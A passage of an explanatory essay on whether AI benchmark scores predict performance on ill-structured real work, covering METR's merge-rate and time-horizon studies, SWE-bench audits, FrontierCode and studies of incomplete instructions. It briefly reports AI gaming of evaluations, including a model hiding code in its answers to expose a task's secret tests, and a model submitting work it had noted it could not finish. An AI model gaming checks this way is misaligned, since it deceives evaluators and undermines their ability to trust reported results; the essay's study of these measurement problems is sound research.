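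5. For a new question, the program takes the ratings and gives a probability of success.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To test the predictions on unfamiliar material, they left whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, out of the program's training. One measure of accuracy is how often the program gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, for which guessing would score 50%.

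| Questions to predict | Program favours the question the model got right | Typical gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 84% | 1 percentage point |
| From unfamiliar tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| From unfamiliar benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

The small gaps in the last column are impressive. They mean that when the program gave a batch of unfamiliar questions a 60% chance of success, the model usually got close to 60% of them right. An average score can't predict success on unfamiliar questions in this way, because it depends on how hard the test questions were. Two tests of the "same" ability can also disagree because one demands more of that ability than the other. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which describes a later version of the study in *Nature*,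 researchers disagreed about whether AI models could reason because their tests demanded very different amounts of reasoning.

But the predictions became less accurate as the questions moved further from the training material, and ill-structured tasks are further away than anything in the table. Zhou and colleagues note that few of their benchmarks involved interaction or decisions that had to adapt to events. None of the 18 scales rates how unclear the goal is, how late the feedback comes or whether mistakes are permanent. Researchers could add such scales, but the program would still need thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and many ill-structured tasks have no agreed way to mark answers.

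### How structured the "economic" tests are

The same difficulty limits what anyone can conclude from Zhu's economic benchmarks. They resemble paid work more than an exam does, but someone has specified every task and how to score it. In the two τ tests, a customer reacts to what the model does, which is a feature of ill-structured tasks. But the customer is simulated, and each task has a correct final state for the bank's or shop's records. A model passes Terminal-Bench by meeting conditions that the benchmark's designers set beforehand.

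GDPval has no such answer key, because its score comes from comparing two pieces of work. Zhu's three-factor method predicted that score especially well, explaining 88% of the variance. This is evidence that model rankings can hold up on tasks without a single right answer. However, GDPval still gives the model a fully specified assignment, and nobody has to live with the result. A model that reports on why customers are leaving the note-taking app doesn't have to decide whether the owner needed a report, or wait a year to learn whether its advice was any good. The score is also a relative rating, like a chess player's, so it shows which model's work tends to win but not how often an employer could use that work.

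These correlations are good evidence that a model's rank on some structured tests predicts its rank on many others, including some that look like office work. They are much weaker evidence about ill-structured tasks, because Mastroianni's point about what intelligence tests sample also applies to leaderboards. A task can be added to a leaderboard only after somebody has worked out how to set and mark it for every model, and by then it has lost much of what made it ill-structured.

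## Comparisons that change only the grading or the instructions

Researchers can restore one feature that was removed when a task was turned into a benchmark, then measure how the score changes. They keep the tasks and models the same and change either how they judge the work or how much they tell the model at the start. If the score falls, the change is the likely cause, whereas a weak correlation between two benchmarks could have many causes. Most of these experiments use programming, where tasks often come with automatic tests and people also decide whether to accept the code.

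### Code that passes its tests but still needs work

In August 2025, METR graded the same code in two ways. Its *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken a person between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests written by the projects' programmers. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none could be added to the project without changes.

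By their rough estimate, the 15 attempts needed 42 minutes of repair on average. The four that had passed the tests needed 26 minutes, about a third of the time that people had taken to do such a task from scratch. The reviewers also recorded what was wrong:

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
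| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the two groups look similar. Passing the tests indicated fairly well whether the code did its main job, but not whether the agent had documented it properly or written it so that others could maintain it.

Four attempts is a small sample, though. If half of all test-passing code were usable, METR would still have had a one in sixteen chance of finding no usable code in four attempts. Both projects also have unusually high standards, because hundreds of people contribute to them. Documentation matters little for a small personal script, such as one that renames photos.

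### Asking maintainers whether they would accept the code

METR ran a larger study in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, then one of the most widely reported coding benchmarks. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and described it as a more reliable subset of an older one (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. In each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code to address it. Some hidden tests check the change, and others check that nothing else has broken.

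The study worked as follows:

1. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. They came from three of the 12 projects, and METR used 95 problems from those projects.
2. METR collected attempts by five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025.
3. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the AI-written changes and said whether they would merge each one, meaning accept it into the project. Nearly all of these changes had passed the automated grader. METR counted the changes that failed it as rejections.
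4. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had accepted years before. Nobody told them who or what had written any of the changes.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions must depend partly on taste or chance. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

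After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, and maintainers would have merged their work on about 21%, which the adjustment raises to a little over 30%. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 17 and 30 points.

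Maintainers' strictness doesn't explain the gap either. METR also tried counting a change as a success if a maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of what they got from the automated grader. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but rejected others because the code broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught.

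METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores. This would matter a lot to forecasters if it held up, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that had not led the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than automated scores.

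Here too, it matters whether the gap is measured in points or as a proportion. METR's counts imply that automated scores rose by about 28 points a year. If adjusted merge rates had always been 55% of the automated scores, they would have risen by about 15 points a year, and the gap would have widened by 13 points a year even though the proportion never changed. So METR's trend is compatible with a constant proportion, and gives forecasters little reason to think that the proportion is changing.

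METR notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a change after a reviewer objects. Better elicitation, such as prompts that spell out a project's standards, might remove many of the faults. METR therefore claims only that someone who reads a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate the models, not that they lacked the ability to write acceptable code. It suggests that this may help explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its 2025 trial.

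### Tests that reject correct work

An automated grader can also be too strict. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

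The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer who had never seen the answers might score only about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, partly because they had memorized some of the material. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a later version of the software that had the required feature.

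OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them all must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

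These audits call into question METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this on a small sample and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem in 27. OpenAI's audit found far more faults, but it covered only problems that a strong model kept failing. Even if maintainers would have merged one in five of the failed changes, the unadjusted gap would shrink only from about 35 points to 26. For these models and projects, the tests were too lenient far more often than too strict. That balance could be different on another benchmark, so an automated score is not necessarily an overestimate.

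### Writing maintainers' standards into the grader

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark that avoids both kinds of error. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it. Programs check some of these conditions, and an AI model judges others, such as readability. One check takes the tests written by the model under evaluation and runs them against the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A change that breaks any essential condition scores zero, and other changes earn points for quality.

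In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The user would see the same text either way, so ordinary tests can miss the mistake. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

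The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. It has larger tasks and 43% more essential conditions, and it puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
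| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% on the new version for Claude Fable 5.2, a later model.

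The eight models rank similarly on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but their scores fell by different proportions. Opus 5.5 kept five-sixths of its score and Kimi K3 kept two-fifths, so multiplying by a single factor would not convert the scores on one version into those on the other. A buyer who saw only the older scores would think these two models were fairly close.

The FrontierCode comparison is looser than METR's, because Cognition changed the tasks as well as the grading. The 45.5% score also includes partial credit for quality, so it isn't a merge rate. Once maintainers have written their judgment down as conditions, applying it becomes much more like a well-defined problem, and a developer could train a model against similar conditions. FrontierCode tests whether models meet standards that experts could put into words in advance, which leaves out a maintainer's objections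 to a change for reasons that never came up before.

### Leaving out part of the instructions

FrontierCode's original task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so a model has to infer some of what the maintainer wants. Other researchers have isolated this feature by cutting the instructions and keeping the grading the same.

Patwardhan and colleagues did this with office work. They shortened GDPval's assignments to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the attached files and how to approach the problem. Human experts graded the results. GPT-5 did worse with the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The result covers only one model, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to code.

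In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in more detail. They used an AI model to find the separate pieces of information in a task, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer, and delete one or two of them. In one condition, the agent could question a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, on a benchmark where agents use software tools.

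| Model | Full instructions | One detail missing | One missing, can ask | Two missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 74 | 39 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50 | 71 | 44 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 45 | 68 | 40 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 45 | 76 | 36 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 53 | 63 | 39 | 66 |

Removing one detail lowered the models' scores by around 40 to 55 points, and asking questions recovered only part of that. The size of the drop depends partly on the researchers' choices. They kept only tasks that three of these models could solve with full instructions, which is why three rows start at 100. They also chose the mix of deletions. In half of the altered tasks, the agents in a trial run had always failed without the detail, and they had reliably worked it out for themselves in only a fifth. The table therefore shows how much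 a missing detail can lower scores, but predicting the loss in an actual office would require knowing how often people leave out something vital.

Pu and colleagues found that vague wording, such as "the file", could be worse than leaving the detail out, because it led agents to make a confident wrong guess. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 coding tasks with incomplete descriptions and found that information about the error had the strongest association with success, ahead of more abstract statements of the goal.

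### Whether models ask

A model can recover a missing detail by asking for it, but only if it notices that it is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these two steps separately. They had GPT-4o shorten the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and gave the full versions to a simulated user. When the instructions required the agent to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions, while two weaker models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1, reached 59% and 54% of theirs.

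Most models were bad at asking questions when asking was optional. When the instructions said only that they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened problems, Claude Haiku 3.5 about 97%, and Qwen 3 Coder about all of them. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing even when the instructions said that questions were critical to success. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked about 91% of the shortened problems and 95% of the complete ones, so missing information did not make it more likely to ask.

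The simulated user makes the recovery look easier than it would be with a real one, because it answered promptly from the full description and could tell the agent which files to change. But the shortened descriptions left out more than real ones do, since people who write an incomplete bug report usually still paste in an error message. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled a gap with what it already knew about the project, which would hide part of the loss.

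Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, set a harder test. They took coding and database tasks and planted three to five gaps in each. Some gaps were missing values, some were ambiguous requests, and some were instructions that contradicted each other. The agent could ask a simulated colleague at any time, but got a useful answer only if its question was about one of the gaps. These are again the percentages of tasks solved at least once in three attempts:

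| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Coding, full information | Coding, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 69 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 85 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 67 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 67 | 2 |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models can do these tasks but lack the judgment to know when they need help. The comparison with full information supports this, but the design exaggerates the effect. The researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 13% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 34% of the time. Much of the drop from 91% to 39% could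 therefore come from a modest weakness that the scoring rule magnifies. The coding results are harder to explain this way, because no model resolved more than about 36% of the gaps.

Many of the gaps appeared only once the work was under way. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task. Reitman's composer also discovered requirements while writing the fugue. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of what it needs to know. Noticing a gap isn't always enough, since Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

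*Asking What Matters* reports that performance often stops improving or declines as models ask more questions, and each question takes up the user's time. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few.

However, developers can train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding each question that asked about a gap and slightly penalizing each irrelevant one. The model then asked better questions and completed more of the work on tasks it had not seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training directly on those tasks did. This is experimental evidence of transfer for a skill that matters in much ill-structured work. But the reward worked only because people had deliberately created the gaps and recorded the right answers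 beforehand.

### Two features out of six

These experiments all show that a score can fall a long way when a benchmark loses one convenient feature, but they don't give a single discount that applies to every benchmark. METR's adjusted merge rates were a little over half of the automated scores, tool-using agents lost about half of their successes when one detail was missing, and coding agents that had to find several missing details solved almost nothing. The size of the drop depends on researchers' choices about how strictly to grade and what to delete from the instructions. There is much less evidence about how the gap changes over time, because only METR's study of maintainers followed it across successive models, and the newest model in that study dates from September 2025.

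The experiments restore only two of the six features of ill-structured tasks, the lack of an agreed check and missing context, and each only in part. The maintainers could say what was wrong with a finished change, and somebody always had the missing detail and would give it to anyone who asked the right question. Somebody has the missing details even in *SWE-Clar* (2026), in which current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 build new software from a client's incomplete requirements. A task there counts as done when the software passes every acceptance test. The owner of the struggling note-taking app can't supply such answers and has no such test.

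The other four features stay the same. The goal is still settled, even if the agent has to ask about it. Feedback comes quickly, the agent works on a private copy of the code, and no rival or customer responds to what it does.

Testing one feature at a time also doesn't show how the features combine. Suppose vague instructions halve a model's success rate and strict human judges halve it too. If the two effects are independent, a task with both features would cut the rate to a quarter of the original. The rate could be lower than that, because a model that has misunderstood the request can't use its own tests to discover the mistake, or higher, if the same careless attempts fail for both reasons. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to vary both the instructions and the judges in one experiment, using the same tasks.

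## How success varies with the clarity and checkability of the task

Researchers can compare tasks that already differ in structure instead of rewriting tasks. To separate structure from difficulty, METR measures difficulty by how long skilled people take. It summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate.

### How METR computes a time horizon

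METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear test of success that a program can apply.
2. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times, with tools for running code. Reviewers look for cheating.
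4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length of task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve.

If a task takes people t hours and the model's 50% horizon is h hours, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The larger b is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies that b is about 0.6. The formula gives the model an 81% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 40-hour one, so success declines gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above the 50% horizon.

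Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes |
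| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. A user who needs reliability might therefore rank Gemini higher, although the ranges overlap too much to be sure of either order.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the length of tasks AI models can finish doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR updated its chart of this trend on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person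 about a working week, and the length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### What a time horizon does not mean

METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do. It also warns that the horizon doesn't apply to every kind of two-hour task. In a later study, METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, attributes the shorter horizons partly to poor perception, so not every gap between fields comes from a lack of structure.

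A model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who knew the project would have been quicker. Most jobs also involve other people and have measures of success that no program can score.

Even within METR's suite, task length leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks must differ in some way other than length that affects whether GPT-5 succeeds.

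The time horizon estimates are also imprecise, though the trend is less so. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

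A model can also pass an automatic check by exploiting it instead of doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its draft answers that revealed a task's secret tests. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when counting cheating as failure, 71 hours when discarding those attempts, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. It considered none of these estimates reliable.

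### The messiness score

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues looked for what else makes a task hard. They gave each task a messiness score out of 16, counting features such as irreversible mistakes and unclear criteria for success. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8.

Each extra point of messiness went with a model success rate 8.1 percentage points lower, relative to the rate expected from the task's length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.25). That is a substantial link for a crude count that treats all 16 features as equally important. But it is a correlation, so messy tasks may also have been harder in ways that neither their length nor the count captured.

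The slope can't be reliably applied to work much messier than METR's tasks, because it can give success rates below zero. For example, deciding what the note-taking app should become might score 12 for messiness, which is 8.8 points above the average. At 8.1 percentage points per point of messiness, the success rate would fall by about 71 percentage points. If models succeed on 60% of average tasks of the same length, they would succeed on −11% of tasks this messy.

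A straight line must fail somewhere, then, but the data don't show where. An S-shaped curve with about the same slope in the middle would fit METR's tasks almost equally well:

| Messiness | Success predicted by a straight line | Success predicted by an S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (average) | 60% | 60% |
| 8 (the messiest task) | 21% | 24% |
| 12 (outside the data) | −11% | 8% |

The predictions differ by 3 points at the edge of the data and by 19 points at a score of 12. The true figure at 12 could also be well above both if messiness beyond some point has little further effect. A forecaster can use the slope to compare two of METR's tasks but not to estimate how well a model would set product strategy.

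Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half. Models did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar rate on both.

### Which half should be the headline

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Anyone who uses the chart that way should want the time horizon for the tasks most like real jobs. On this view, METR should feature its result for the messier half of the tasks and treat the result for the cleaner half as secondary.

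The reply is that the growth rate of the time horizon matters more than its current length. METR's author regards the long-run trend as the most important result. Because the trend is similar in the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, basing the headline figure on messier tasks would mostly delay each milestone. If the horizon on the messier half were a quarter of the published one, models would reach any given task length two doublings later, or about eight months later if horizons double every four months.

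The critics are right about the level of performance, since an employer who wants to know what a model can do today can't ignore a fourfold difference. But a figure from the messier half would be a poor headline too, because those tasks still have automatic scoring and a messiness of 8 at most. It would describe slightly untidy software tasks, and readers might mistake it for a figure about jobs.

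The reply assumes that the two trends are similar, but the evidence for that is thin. The original suite had only about 170 tasks, and a METR author says there are too few data for some analyses of subsets. The models tested were also much weaker than later ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the paper, puts o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes. Since then, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found that progress accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

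### Software that models can check for themselves

Software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas are even cleaner than METR's. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that models' 50% horizons were about 20 times longer on these tasks. He had previously expected a factor of about four, and now thought that well over 100 was plausible. A factor of 20 would extend Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 240 hours, or six working weeks.

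The estimate comes partly from Greenblatt's own trials, described in the Redwood Research post. He gave a team of AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. After an hour or two of his guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. They did much worse on an AI research task that required improving something already close to its best. Its results were just as easy to check, but the agents made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

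Nobody timed people doing the same work, and the estimate is only for the task length at which models succeed half the time. Greenblatt thought the length at which they succeed 90% of the time was far shorter even on these tasks, more like hours or days than months.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that METR developed with Epoch AI, offers firmer evidence. The model must rebuild an entire program without seeing the source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of them hidden. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. In METR's announcement of the first results, Rein (2026) called them evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

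Two to 17 weeks is roughly 7 to 57 times Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite, a range that includes Greenblatt's factor of 20. But one success doesn't establish a 50% horizon. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led *MirrorCode* with 56%, while every model failed on the most complex programs. The models had probably also seen some of the original code during training. Epoch AI doubts that this explains the results, since models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had partly memorised. METR has suggested that models do better on *MirrorCode* because it gives a precise specification to check against, and because companies already train models on similar work. If the second explanation is right, some of the gap reflects practice and would be smaller on checkable tasks of an unfamiliar kind.

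### Tasks inside AI companies

Greenblatt thought the gap in the other direction was much smaller. He estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half or a third of those on METR's suite, and he did not think the difference was growing quickly.

More recent figures suggest a larger gap. In November, OpenAI published data on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These rates imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about a twentieth of the working week that METR's updated chart shows for the best models.

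The comparison is rough. OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people. A person who steps in to save time may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded. An employee can also do more work in two hours than a newcomer can. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the average depends on the mix of work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured by METR, but the criticism doesn't depend entirely on them. Naam's figures imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and the longest horizon in the table above, 3.1 hours, is about 15 times that.

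OpenAI's figures don't clearly support Naam's further claim that real-world performance is improving far more slowly than the chart suggests. In March, agents finished 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they finished 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the four success rates gives a doubling time of between two and a half and five months, close to METR's own estimate. Naam's claim concerns 80% success between June and October, and progress at that level may have been slower. If so, agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally is improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

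### A search for the cause that found almost nothing

If checkability matters as much as Greenblatt thinks, it should also affect success within METR's suite. To test this, a researcher using METR's data in 2026 had GPT-5.4 enter each task's working environment and grade the task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether mistakes were reversible and whether the task needed new ideas. The researcher then compared four recent models' success rates on each task with the rates predicted from their time horizons.

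The three features that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Across the wider set, only one feature had a significant effect in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of three measures. That feature was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and models did better when it could.

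The most likely explanation is that METR's tasks are too similar. All of them are scored automatically, and most are software, machine-learning or cybersecurity problems. Suppose that lacking a usable check lowers success by 30 points, and that other factors make success vary with a standard deviation of 30 points. If half the tasks lacked a check, the correlation between having one and success would be 0.45. If only one task in twenty lacked a check, the correlation would be 0.21, which could easily go undetected in a small sample.

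The effect would be even harder to see on short tasks. On Opus 4.6's curve, a horizon 20 times longer would raise success from 50% to 86% on a 12-hour task, but only from 86% to 97% on a 36-minute task. Just 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more.

Grading errors probably contributed. The researcher found some features hard to define and checked only a few of the model's grades by hand. This may partly explain why the 2025 messiness score did better on a similar comparison. It adds up 16 features, which averages out some of the errors in grading each one, while the later analysis mostly took features one at a time. Cheating could also have hidden a real advantage, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets zero. If models cheat most where they can find the automatic check, checkable tasks would get most of those zeros.

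The remaining possibility is that checkability matters less than people think, and models do well on *MirrorCode* because they have practised similar work. The null result can't rule this out. It is weak evidence against a gap between METR's suite and very different kinds of work, but stronger evidence that forecasters can't use a simple label to predict which of METR's tasks a model will fail.

### New ideas with and without a check

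Mathematics helps to separate two obstacles that usually occur together, the need for new ideas and the difficulty of checking an answer, because a computer can check a proof even when finding it takes ideas that nobody has had. In 2026 models solved many famous open problems, which they should have failed to do if the need for new ideas were what stopped them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so models did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples.

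The best-known case is a poor test of originality. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. A result on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, is a better test. Researchers had widely assumed that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, but Anthropic reported in October that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input.

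METR's newest tests include work that people have to judge. In one, models design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In another, they rate philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had also used this kind of task to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The results in the bottom row come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

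| | Mostly known methods | New ideas needed |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | *MirrorCode*: rebuilt a program that would take a person weeks | Mathematics: settled famous open problems |
| People have to judge the result | Rating philosophical arguments: worse than people | Designing AI evaluations: METR staff considered none useful |

The models succeeded in the top row and fell short in the bottom one, whether or not the work needed new ideas. This suggests that missing checks are a larger obstacle than the need for new ideas, though not a fixed one. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful.

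The four kinds of work also differ in ways other than checking and novelty. Developers have trained models heavily on mathematics, and OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, far more effort than anyone would spend on rating an argument. Needing new ideas can still slow progress. Greenblatt's agents made months' worth of progress on ordinary software but about a week's worth on the research task. More computing power and stronger models let a system try many more ideas, but it needs a check to tell which ones worked.

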